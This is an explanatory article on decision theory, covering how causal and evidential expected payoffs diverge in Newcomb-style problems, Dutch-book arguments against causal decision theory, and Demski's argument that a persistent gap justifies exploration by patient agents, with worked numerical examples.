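# When causal and evidential expectations disagree: the argument that the disagreement justifies exploration, and the agents who never learn

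## What are the two expectations, and how can they disagree?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person or a program) should choose, given its beliefs and desires. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. The rule doesn't specify which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory uses the probability that each outcome would happen if the agent took the action, while evidential decision theory uses the probability the agent should give each outcome on learning that it takes the action.

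For most everyday choices, the two expectations agree. Studying makes a student more likely to pass, and it is also good evidence that she will. The expectations disagree when an action is a sign of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between "efficacy" and "auspiciousness". An efficacious act produces a good outcome, while an auspicious act is evidence of one.

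In April 2021 Abram Demski, who works on the foundations of decision theory, argued that if an agent faces the same kind of choice many times and its causal and evidential expectations for some action stay far apart, the disagreement is itself a reason to try the action. A patient agent that expects no irreversible harm should then see the two expectations converge, but an impatient agent, or one that fears disaster, may rationally never try the action. The argument draws on the theory of choice and the theory of learning by experiment.

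### Computing the two expectations

Let U be the agent's payoff and a an action. The evidential expectation, edt(a), is E(U | a), the payoff the agent expects given the news that it takes a. The counterfactual expectation, cdt(a), is E(U | do(a)), the payoff it expects if it were to take a.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give a version in which the difference is easy to see. They suppose a hidden state s, some fact that the agent cannot observe and that may influence both what it does and what it receives. In their model the two expectations are:

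edt(a) = Σ P(s | a) × E(U | s, a)

cdt(a) = Σ P(s) × E(U | s, a)

Both sums run over the possible hidden states and differ only in the weight they give each state. The evidential sum uses the agent's beliefs about s after it updates on the fact that it takes a, while the causal sum uses its beliefs before that update. The "do" notation comes from causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To compute do(a), one erases every arrow into the action and sets the action to a, so that it no longer carries information about its causes.

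The gap between the two sums is cdt(a) − edt(a). It is zero if the action provides no evidence about the hidden state or if the hidden state doesn't affect the payoff.

The term cdt(a) can stand for the expectation given by any method of evaluating "what if I did this?" It is called a "causal expectation" in the special case where the method follows physical causes, but a method can also follow logical connections. For example, if two computers run the same program, neither output physically causes the other, yet one could reasonably hold that if the first computer had given a different answer, the second would have too. Demski, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), counts any such method as counterfactual reasoning, whichever kind of connection it follows.

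### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of disagreement is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either a large closed box or both that box and a small one whose contents it can see. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put money in the large box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone. The usual amounts are $1,000 and $1,000,000, but Demski's smaller ones make the arithmetic easier, with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one.

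Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The chance that the large box is full is 90% given that the agent takes one box, so edt(one box) = 0.9 × 10 = $9. The chance is 10% given that the agent takes both, so edt(both) = 1 + 0.1 × 10 = $2.

The causal expectations use the same probability p that the large box is full for both actions, because nothing the agent does now can change the box's contents. That gives cdt(one box) = 10p and cdt(both) = 1 + 10p, so taking both is better by a dollar whatever p is. But p depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to take one box, because the predictor was guessing that choice. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both has p = 0.5.

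| Agent's probability of taking one box | cdt(one box) | edt(one box) | cdt(both) | edt(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $9.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| 10% | $1.80 | $9.00 | $2.80 | $2.00 |
| 1% | $1.08 | $9.00 | $2.08 | $2.00 |

At even odds, both gaps are $4 in size. As the agent becomes surer that it will take both boxes, the gap for that action shrinks almost to zero, while the gap for taking one box, which the agent now hardly expects to do, grows to almost $8.

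Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the case for each side in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The case for taking one box is that people who do so almost always leave richer, and getting money is the only goal in the problem. The case for taking both is that a friend who could see inside the large box would advise it whether the box was full or empty, and it seems odd to reject advice that one knows in advance. An agent that reasons counterfactually can also take one box. If it regards the prediction as depending logically on its own choice, its counterfactual expectations are $9 for one box and $2 for both, the same as its evidential expectations.

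The evidential expectation of an action can also be lower than the counterfactual one. Schwarz considers a story tobacco companies once promoted, in which smoking does not cause cancer but a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −10, and the chance of cancer is 80% given that one smokes and 20% given that one does not. Then edt(smoke) is −7 and edt(abstain) is −2. For someone who thinks herself equally likely to smoke or abstain, the overall chance of cancer is 50%, so cdt(smoke) is −4 and cdt(abstain) is −5. The counterfactual expectation therefore favors smoking, and many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem find the evidential advice to abstain hard to accept. A choice is called Newcomblike when its payoff depends on a prediction of the action, or on something else that is correlated with the action but not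 caused by it.

### What experience can correct

Suppose the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, receiving a payoff and revising its beliefs each time. Demski's basic constraint on counterfactual beliefs in this setting is that if an agent believes B would lead to A, and B happens, then A should happen too. An agent can therefore test a belief about what an action would do by taking the action. If it expects a payoff of 3 but averages 8 over a hundred tries, it has to revise its belief. In some problems, including repeated Newcomb problems, even trying the action may not settle the disagreement.

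An agent that never takes the action never observes a payoff to compare with its expectation of 3. It may have indirect evidence, such as general knowledge of how the world works or reports from others who have tried the action. But applying that evidence to its own case requires a further assumption, for instance that what happened to others would happen to it too. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, proposed that a learning agent's counterfactuals should not contain errors that someone could systematically correct, but conceded that this requirement does not constrain counterfactuals about actions the agent never takes.

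The evidential expectation edt(a) is undefined if the agent is certain that it will not take a. It depends on P(s | a), which is the probability of s and a together divided by the probability of a, and that divisor is then zero. The causal expectation cdt(a) is still defined because it uses P(s) instead. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action some positive probability. A tiny probability is enough to make edt(a) well defined, but it doesn't make it accurate, since an agent that has hardly ever taken an action has hardly any experience of what follows it.

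An agent with a fixed rule for choosing can still be unsure what it will choose. One possible reason is that it has not finished the calculation. The 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, but someone who has not worked it out can sensibly give a probability of one in ten to its being a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise theory of this kind of uncertainty. It describes a logical inductor, a reasoner whose probabilities are prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. The traders are simple programs that buy and sell at these prices while a separate process gradually produces proofs. If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk only what it spent before the proof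 appeared, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day without end. In a logical inductor, no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. This condition relaxes an older test of rationality, which forbids any Dutch book (a set of bets, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss). The paper proves that a computable logical inductor exists, though its construction is far too slow for practical use and its guarantees hold only in the long run. For an agent built on such a market, "I will take action a" is another statement with a price, and each trader resembles a hypothesis that gains influence when its bets pay off.

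### Paying to find out

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do because it can learn something before making later choices. Suppose a driver knows that a flood has closed one of two roads but has no idea which, and she would lose 40 minutes by picking the wrong one. Finding out by phone before she sets out would save her 20 minutes on average, so the value of that information to her is 20 minutes.

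Trying an action sacrifices more payoff than other ways of getting information, and the benefit arrives later. The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight an agent gives next round's payoff relative to this round's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff ten rounds away keeps about 35% of its value. At 0.5, it keeps about 0.1%. A steady 5 per round, starting now, is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and 5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent is shortsighted if its discount factor is too low for later gains to make up for the payoff lost in a trial.

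Patience doesn't help if the action is a trap, meaning that it does irreversible harm that no later learning can make up for. Demski's example is a button that destroys the world.

Designers of learning programs often rely on forced exploration, a rule that makes the agent take every action now and then, whatever it believes. This guarantees feedback on every action, but also that the agent will eventually press the button. If it has a 1% chance of doing so each round, it has a more than 99% chance of doing so within 500 rounds. Demski therefore prefers deliberate exploration, in which the agent takes an action that looks worse now only when what it may learn is enough to justify it. According to a comment on *Open Problems Regarding Counterfactuals*, the problem with exploration already arises in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

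### A safe action and a doubtful one

For example, an agent might choose each round between a safe action and a doubtful one. It knows that the safe action always yields 5. The doubtful action has a counterfactual expectation of 3 and an evidential expectation of 8.

Beliefs that produce these numbers are easy to find. Suppose the doubtful action pays 10 if some hidden condition holds and nothing otherwise. The agent gives the condition a probability of 0.3, so cdt is 3. If it learned that it was taking the doubtful action, it would raise that probability to 0.8, so edt is 8. The two beliefs are consistent as long as the agent thinks its probability of taking the doubtful action is at most 3/8. If that probability were higher, the cases where it takes the action and the condition holds would alone have a probability above 0.3.

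An agent that follows this round's counterfactual expectations compares 3 for the doubtful action with 5 for the safe one, and chooses the safe one. It receives 5, as it expected, and learns nothing about the doubtful action, so it faces the same choice in the next round. If the doubtful action would average 3 whenever the agent took it, avoiding it is the right policy. If it would average 8, the agent misses out on 3 in every round and can't discover this from the payoffs it collects.

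## Why is a lasting disagreement a fault, and why do rare actions escape the charge?

The agent that avoids the doubtful action has two expectations for it, 3 and 8, and the payoffs it collects never contradict either. Demski argued in 2020 that holding both is still a fault, because a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can use the difference to guarantee a profit at the agent's expense. The size of the profit depends on the probability the agent assigns to taking the action.

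### A bet the agent buys and always sells back

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to taking the doubtful action this round. Just before it chooses, a bookmaker offers it a bet. If the agent takes the doubtful action, the bet pays the action's yield minus 3, which is the agent's counterfactual expectation for that action. The agent therefore receives 7 if the action yields 10 and owes 3 if it yields nothing. If the agent takes the safe action, the bet pays nothing and the bookmaker keeps the price.

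The agent isn't choosing yet, so it treats its coming action as an uncertain fact and values the bet as it would a bet on the weather. Given that it takes the doubtful action, it expects 8, which makes the bet worth 8 − 3 = 5. The chance that it takes that action is 0.1, so the bet is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 overall. Since the bookmaker asks only 0.4, the agent buys.

While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 0.2. The agent now has four options, which it compares by their counterfactual expectations:

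| Option | Action | Bet or sale | Price already paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action, keep the bet | 5 | 0 | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| Safe action, sell the bet | 5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 4.8 |
| Doubtful action, keep the bet | 3 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Doubtful action, sell the bet | 3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Selling is better by 0.2 whichever action the agent prefers. If it takes the safe action, the bet is void. If it takes the doubtful one, it counterfactually expects a payoff of 3, so it expects the bet to pay 3 − 3 = 0. So it sells. It paid 0.4 and got back 0.2, so it loses 0.2 whatever happens next.

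The same method works for any action with a gap. The bet pays U − cdt(a) when edt(a) is the higher expectation, and cdt(a) − U when it is the lower. Before the choice the bet is worth P(a) times the size of the gap, and during the choice it is worth nothing. Demski's bookmaker buys the bet back at half the selling price, so the sure loss is less than half of the bet's initial value. A greedier bookmaker could buy the bet back for almost nothing and take nearly all of its initial value, but no more.

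The bookmaker needs only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), all of which the agent also knows, so it doesn't have to predict the agent. One might object that by the time the agent sells, it has learned which action it is taking. Demski answers that the agent makes no observation between the two offers, and that an agent that will sell no matter what it learns should not have bought in the first place.

He concludes only that the two expectations should agree, and does not claim that the argument vindicates evidential decision theory. But a proof by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Fusco sets out in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, gives a reason to think that the counterfactual expectation is the one that will change. If an agent does take action a, then "if I took a, s would follow" is true exactly when s is true. The probability of that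 counterfactual given a must therefore equal the ordinary probability of s given a. In the example, the agent would change its estimate from 3 to 8 as soon as it learned that it was taking the doubtful action.

### Earlier versions

Demski's first argument was about learning rather than bets. In 2018 he required that nobody should be able to systematically correct an agent's counterfactuals. In his example, an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees its move first, so the agent always gets 0. On one way of setting up the counterfactuals, the other move would always have earned it 1. As Demski describes it, an agent that follows these counterfactuals keeps picking whichever side it least expects itself to pick, and its expected payoff for each side settles at 1/2, even though it always receives 0. If offered a sure 1/4 to sit out, it would keep playing because it expects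 1/2. The agent loses payoff without a bookmaker being involved, and anyone watching could correct its mistake.

His first Dutch book, in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), used a puzzle called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted where the agent will be, and the agent must stay or run. A causal reasoner thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping either way, but once it has acted, it expects to find Death waiting. The bookmaker lets it combine its choice with a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. By the causal calculation this bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent accepts. Once it has acted, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now sees no chance of surviving, so it accepts again. It loses 0.5 whether or not it survives, because the two payments of 3 cancel if it does and neither is made if it doesn't.

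Alex Appel objected that adding bets can change the problem. Suppose an agent can go left for 0 or right for −10, and would almost never go right unless a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, in which case it would lose another 1,000. Then cdt(right) is −10 and edt(right) is −1,010. To exploit that gap with a bet like the one in Damascus, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right, for example by promising it 12 for going right unharmed. But then right is the best action, and going right is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski replied with bets worth about a millionth of a unit, which are too small to change the choice. The bookmaker sells them before the choice and reverses them during it. In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* Demski asked what assumptions a general theorem would need. The 2020 argument keeps this order of sale and reversal.

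### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, reached a similar result using a predictor. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so the evidential expectation of buying it is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25.

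A causal reasoner holds the contents fixed. Every prediction leaves at least one box full, so the buyer's probabilities that each box is full must add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Buying that box has a causal expectation of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so the buyer takes it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that turns this expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

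Demski's recipe applies to any choice with a gap, while this one needs a particular scenario. But the gap here belongs to the action the buyer actually takes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is sure it will take both boxes can confine the gap to an option it never takes. The buyer can't, because as soon as it expects to take one box, the other looks better.

Causal decision theorists could reply that the buyer might be unpredictable, but the seller needs very little accuracy. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer's causal expectation is still at least 5 cents, and the seller still makes 5.5 cents on average. They could also reply that the buyer might toss a coin, but causal decision theory never strictly favors the coin over both boxes, and a seller who could see the toss might empty them. Discussing a closely related case in *Risk-averse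 Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) replies that causal decision theory recommends the gamble only to risk-neutral agents, so a cautious agent can decline.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed an earlier Dutch book, in which pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor foresaw it and pays $1 if the predictor did not. Afterwards the agent may bet that the prediction was accurate, to win $0.50 or lose $1.50. An agent that presses and then bets loses $0.50 whatever the prediction was. Causal decision theory seems to favor pressing if the agent thinks the predictor probably expected it to press. Schwarz replies in *A dutch book against CDT?* that a causal reasoner should keep revising its beliefs about its own act as it deliberates, until they are stable. The best stable state is to leave the button alone and take the bet, which is worth $0.50. Revising beliefs in this way avoids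 Ahmed's loss, but not the loss from the two boxes, where neither buying a box nor declining is stable.

One can also object that all these cases only show an agent planning one thing and doing another, which evidential reasoners do too. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, an evidential reasoner would pay beforehand to commit itself to taking one, yet would take both once it saw the money. Demski raised this worry in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) and asked why we should single out the one kind of inconsistency that only causal reasoners show. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in the transparent case the agent sees the boxes' contents between planning and choosing. Between Monday and Tuesday, the only change is that the buyer now faces the choice. The same is true of the two offers in Demski's argument.

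### Must the agent be unsure what it will do?

Demski's bet is worth something only because the agent gives the doubtful action some probability. If the agent were certain to take the safe action, the bet would be worth 0 × 5 = 0 from the start, and edt(a) would be undefined. A defender of causal decision theory can say that such certainty is normal, since an agent that knows how it ranks its actions knows which one it will take. The causal and evidential expectations then have to agree only for that action, and the defender can grant that they do.

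Some philosophers doubt that an agent should have probabilities for its own options while it deliberates. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, describe a long-standing dispute over this. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, claims only that such probabilities play no useful role in deliberation, not that they are always incoherent. Demski borrows a reply from the literature that an imp on the agent's shoulder could watch it and form probabilities about what it will do, so the agent should be able to do the same. But Demski offers the imp only as an aid to intuition, and the imp never has to choose, so it never reaches the step where the agent sells the bet back.

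He has three better answers. First, a real agent may have to act before it finishes the calculation, and so can be unsure of its choice, as with the digit of π. Second, a designer can make certainty impossible with a "chicken rule", under which the agent refuses any action it can prove it will take. Third, a decision theory is supposed to advise agents in general, including those who don't know what they will do or don't always follow the theory. Defenders of causal decision theory already rely on this third point when they use the smoking gene as a counterexample to evidential reasoning, since it is hard to see how an agent that consistently followed either theory could face that case.

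Demski gets only a weaker result for an action with zero probability. Suppose the bookmaker pays the agent 0.01 to accept a bet that pays U − 4 if it takes the doubtful action. The agent is sure that it won't, so it accepts. When it then evaluates the doubtful action, it counterfactually expects to lose 1 on the bet, so it would rather pay 0.5 to cancel. It therefore prefers taking the action with a sure loss of 0.49 on the bets to taking it and keeping the bet. This preference is odd, but the agent loses nothing because it takes the safe action.

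### Forced exploration and other objections

Alex Mennen pointed out that the argument breaks under forced exploration, which seems an easy way to give every action a positive probability. Suppose the agent intends to take the safe action and sell the bet, but a built-in rule makes it take the doubtful action 10% of the time, while it still holds the bet. In the forced cases it gains 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 on average, by its evidential expectation. In the other 90% of cases it loses 0.2. Its overall expected gain is 0.1 × 4.6 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. There is no Dutch book, because the agent sells the bet exactly when the bet is void.

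Demski accepts that this agent isn't Dutch-booked. He replies that causal decision theory still ranks selling above keeping for every action, and so recommends a Dutch book to an agent whose actions all have positive probability. This criticizes the theory's advice, but it doesn't establish the original charge that the exploring agent will lose money.

Mennen also considered an agent that is unsure what it will do because it expects news before it chooses. If the news raised its counterfactual expectation for the doubtful action from 3 to 6, the bet would be worth 3 to the agent, and it wouldn't sell the bet for 0.2. The argument therefore works only if the uncertainty lasts until the agent chooses, for example because a calculation is still unfinished when it acts.

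Another commenter asked whether buying the bet might change what the agent does. If so, the agent should value the bet using the probability of taking the action after buying it, which may not be 0.1. Demski suggests multiplying the stakes by 0.001, so that they could sway only choices that were already almost tied. He adds that ordinary Dutch book arguments make the same assumption, and that people can bet on an election in which they also vote. He concedes that this is not fully convincing, since different laws of probability might apply to things an agent can influence, though he doesn't know what those laws would be.

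A rule that ranks options by counterfactual expectation puts selling the bet above keeping it, whatever the agent believes, because selling is part of the choice. This answers another objection, from a reader who argued that causal decision theory is a rule for choosing, not for believing, so a causal reasoner never really believes the doubtful action would yield 3. The reader accepted this answer on reflection.

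### Rare actions over many rounds

If the agent gives the doubtful action a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the bet is worth only 0.005 before the choice, and the sure loss must stay below 0.0025. The classical standard treats this as just as bad as losing 0.2, because it counts any sure loss as irrational. *CDT=EDT=UDT* contrasts that standard with a more relaxed one from learning theory, which requires only that nobody can take too much from the agent in total. Logical inductors meet a standard of this kind.

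By the relaxed standard, what matters is how fast the action's probability falls. Suppose the gap stays at 5 and the bookmaker returns every round, scaling his prices to the probability. The agent loses 0.2 in a round where the probability is 0.1, and proportionally less when it is lower. Its total losses are then:

| Probability of the doubtful action in round n | After 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
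|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 200 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 / n | 0.59 | 1.50 | 2.88 |
| 0.1 / n² | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the probability falls as 1/n, the total grows slowly but without limit. In the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the eight after them, and so on. When the probability falls as 1/n², the corresponding sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the bookmaker can never take more than about 0.33. Scaling down the stakes, as Demski suggests, doesn't affect this contrast, because a thousandth of an unlimited sum is still unlimited.

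The same sums give the expected number of times the agent takes the action. With a probability of 0.1/n, that number grows without limit. With 0.1/n², it never exceeds 0.17, so there is at least an 83% chance that the agent never takes the action. The bookmaker can no longer keep exploiting the agent in the same case where the agent stops gathering experience.

In April 2021 Demski wrote that the two expectations should converge for actions whose probability stays above some fixed minimum. He thought this could probably be extended to actions whose probability falls towards zero, as long as the probabilities sum to infinity. That would cover probabilities that fall as 1/n but not as 1/n².

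An agent could end up in the uncovered case by choosing as it does in the example. It takes the safe action every round and becomes more confident that it will do so again. If its probability of taking the doubtful action falls fast enough, the gap can stay at 5 forever while the agent loses almost nothing in bets. To cover this case, Demski needs something that keeps the probability from falling so fast. He proposes that the gap itself gives a patient agent a reason to keep trying the action.

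## How does the disagreement itself give a reason to try the action?

Demski made this argument in a comment dated 13 April 2021. As long as an agent's causal and evidential expectations for an action differ widely, the agent has an open question about that action, which it can answer by trying the action.

Demski means deliberate exploration, which he calls "VOI-exploration" in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, after the value of information. A commenter in the discussion of *An environment for studying counterfactuals* argues that exploring early in a long problem makes sense because it informs later choices, but that exploring in a one-off choice only to make the counterfactuals well defined is "a hack". Demski's argument requires only the first kind of exploration.

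### The argument step by step

The passage of the comment that contains the argument is only a few sentences long and leaves some steps implicit. In full, the argument is:

1. The agent's counterfactual and evidential expectations for an action stay far apart, round after round.
2. The agent considers a hypothesis on which the evidential number is the correct counterfactual one. If this hypothesis is true, the action would yield what the agent expects on the news that it takes it.
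3. The agent keeps giving this hypothesis some credence, p.
4. Taking the action would test the hypothesis.
5. If the hypothesis is true, finding out is worth a lot, because the agent can then choose better in every later round.
6. A patient agent that fears no irreversible harm therefore takes the action often enough that its probabilities, summed over all rounds, grow without limit.
7. Taking the action that often gives the agent enough experience to bring the two expectations together, so the gap does not last after all.

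The argument works by contradiction. A gap can last only if the action becomes very rare, but a lasting gap gives the agent a reason to keep the action from becoming rare. Demski offered this as a conjecture. The final step rests on his view, from the same comment, that the gap should probably close whenever the probabilities sum to infinity.

He later restated the claim in the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, writing that if the disagreement persists, the agent will try the action "infinitely often" to test it. He described this as the limiting behavior as discounting weakens, and again assumed that the agent isn't worried about traps. This fits the earlier version because, by a standard theorem of probability, if the agent's probabilities of taking an action are accurate, it takes that action infinitely often exactly when they sum to infinity.

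### What a trial costs and what it can gain

Demski gives no numbers, but the example of the safe and doubtful actions supplies them. The safe action yields 5. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about the doubtful action. With credence p it thinks the action would average 8, and with credence 1 − p it thinks the action would average 3. Suppose also that one trial reveals which is true. (If payoffs vary from round to round, the agent may need several trials, which raises the cost.)

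If the true figure is 8, the agent gains 3 in the round of the trial and 3 in every round after that, because it keeps taking the doubtful action. With a discount factor of γ, this is worth 3/(1 − γ). If the true figure is 3, the agent loses 2 once and goes back to the safe action. It should therefore try the doubtful action if

p × 3/(1 − γ) > (1 − p) × 2

| Discount factor | Value of gaining 3 in every round | Credence p above which a trial pays |
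|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.0625 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 0.0066 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 0.0007 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the current round, so information has no value to it. It tries the doubtful action only if p is above 0.4, where the weighted average of the two hypotheses' payoffs, 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3, equals the safe payoff of 5. The thresholds in the other rows are lower only because those agents value information.

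For example, suppose p = 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The doubtful action averages 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, so the agent expects to lose 1.5 this round by trying it. But it also has a 10% chance of gaining 3 in every later round. Those gains would be worth 27 after discounting, so the chance of them is worth 2.7, and the trial is worth 1.2 on balance. Strictly, this agent's counterfactual expectation is now 3.5 rather than 3, because it gives some credence to the higher figure, but the difference hardly matters when p is small.

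For the general formula, let the safe action yield s, and let c and e be the counterfactual and evidential numbers for the doubtful action, with c below s and e above it. The agent should try the doubtful action if

p/(1 − p) > (1 − γ) × (s − c)/(e − s)

The left side is the odds that the evidential number is right. On the right, s − c is the loss from a failed trial and e − s is the gain per round from a successful one. As γ approaches 1, the right side approaches zero, so any credence above zero justifies the trial if the agent is patient enough. The lower p is, the more patient the agent must be. In the example, a credence of 0.01 requires a discount factor above about 0.985, while a credence of one in a million requires one above about 0.9999985.

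Such thresholds also arise in richer models. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, describe commuters who believe an untried road is probably slower than their usual one. Those with a discount factor below 1/3 never try it, while sufficiently patient ones start with it.

An agent that would gain from a trial should usually run it at once. Waiting a round multiplies the net gain by γ, and in this example the agent learns nothing by waiting.

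### How the gap closes

If the trial succeeds, the counterfactual expectation rises from 3 to 8, because the agent's belief about what would happen if it took the action has to match what happens when it does. If the trial fails, the evidential expectation falls from 8 to 3, because the agent has now seen what happens when it takes the action. If the action's true average is between the two, say 6, the counterfactual expectation rises by 3 and the evidential one falls by 2.

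Demski's argument therefore requires only that the evidential expectation of 8 might be right, and that the agent would act differently if it were. The agent may have little basis for the 8 if it has hardly ever taken the doubtful action, and Demski grants that there is no reason to expect evidential expectations to be well informed about actions the agent never tries.

### Gaps that cannot change the choice

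The requirement that the agent would act differently rules out many gaps. Suppose the evidential expectation is 4 instead of 8, while the counterfactual expectation is still 3 and the safe action still yields 5. A trial loses 1 if the evidential number is right and 2 if the counterfactual number is right. In both cases the agent goes back to the safe action, so it can't use what it learned. Information has no instrumental value if it does not affect one's choice, a general principle that *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) also relies on. This gap therefore gives the agent no reason to try the action, however patient it is and however high its credence in the 4.

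The size of the gap is not what matters. The evidential number has to be above the best alternative and the counterfactual number below it, as these cases show:

| cdt | edt | Size of gap | Effect when the safe action yields 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | A trial pays if p is high enough |
| 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 | A trial pays if p is high enough |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | The gap gives no reason for a trial |
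| −1,000 | 4 | 1,004 | The gap gives no reason for a trial |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | The agent takes the action anyway |

In the last case the agent needs no special reason to explore. It prefers the doubtful action because of its counterfactual expectation, takes it, and learns from the payoffs whether 8 was too high. An agent that overrates an action tends to correct the mistake this way, through its ordinary choices. Demski's argument is needed for actions the agent underrates, because it may otherwise never correct those mistakes.

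He conjectured that in environments where learning is possible, *all* counterfactual expectations converge to evidential ones if the agent is sufficiently farsighted. This is too strong as stated. He reasons that the agent will want to test the evidential expectation because a large change in its counterfactual expectations would be valuable to it. But if the agent can always get 5 from another action, raising its expectation for this one from −1,000 to 4 is worth nothing, because it would still choose the other action.

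Some of these gaps may close for other reasons. The agent might give a little credence to a third hypothesis, on which the doubtful action yields 9, and try the action because of that. Its alternatives might also change. If the safe action yields only 3.5 in one round out of ten, it matters in those rounds whether the doubtful action yields 3 or 4. A patient agent could wait for such a round to try the doubtful action, since it would lose only 0.5 if the action failed. Neither reason comes from the gap alone, and an agent whose alternatives never change may have neither.

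Demski later co-wrote *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which has a narrower requirement. It describes an agent that chooses an option in each round and estimates the reward it will get. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent may keep rejecting it only under two conditions. The agent must keep testing the hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. If the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in only finitely many rounds, the agent never has to test it. For example, if one option pays 1/3 and another pays 2/3, the agent can ignore a hypothesis that recommends the first and accurately promises 1/3.

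By the same rule, an agent that reliably gets 5 from the safe action would have to test a promise of 8 from the doubtful one, but not a promise of 4. The theory supports limiting the argument to gaps between the two expectations that could change the agent's choice. It doesn't prove that the expectations converge even in those cases, because it covers only rewards the agent actually receives and doesn't define counterfactual ones.

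Errors that affect the choice can also last. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study a firm that chooses an advertising level x at a cost of x²/2. Its sales are an unknown intercept plus an unknown slope times x, plus noise. Suppose the intercept and slope are both 10. The best level is then 10, which earns 10 + 100 − 50 = 60 on average. A firm that believes the intercept is 26 and the slope is 8 will choose a level of 8. It expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90, and average sales are 10 + 80 = 90, so its results never contradict its beliefs. It earns 58 on average and thinks a level of 10 would earn only 56.

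The firm values information and does experiment. But once it is confident enough, further experiments are worth so little that it keeps shrinking them, and the total information they yield is finite, much as the sum of 1/n² is. Kaji and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can persist at every discount factor below 1, and they conclude that only infinite patience justifies complete learning. Their firm faces an ordinary learning problem, with no predictor and no difference between causal and evidential reasoning. Even so, the result bears on Demski's claim that the agent tries the action infinitely often as discounting weakens. We can't safely take that claim to mean that every agent above some fixed level of patience learns the value of every action.

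A weaker claim about payoffs has better support. Fudenberg and He consider learners with finitely many actions and outcomes, and a broad class of starting beliefs. They prove that as the discount factor approaches 1, the average payoff of an optimal learner approaches what it would earn if it knew the truth. If the doubtful action yields 8, an agent that always avoids it earns 3 less per round than it could, so it falls short of this standard. If the action yields 4, an agent that always avoids it loses nothing, even if it still expects 3. The result suggests that patience removes errors that greatly reduce the agent's payoff, but not harmless ones.

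### Where the credence comes from

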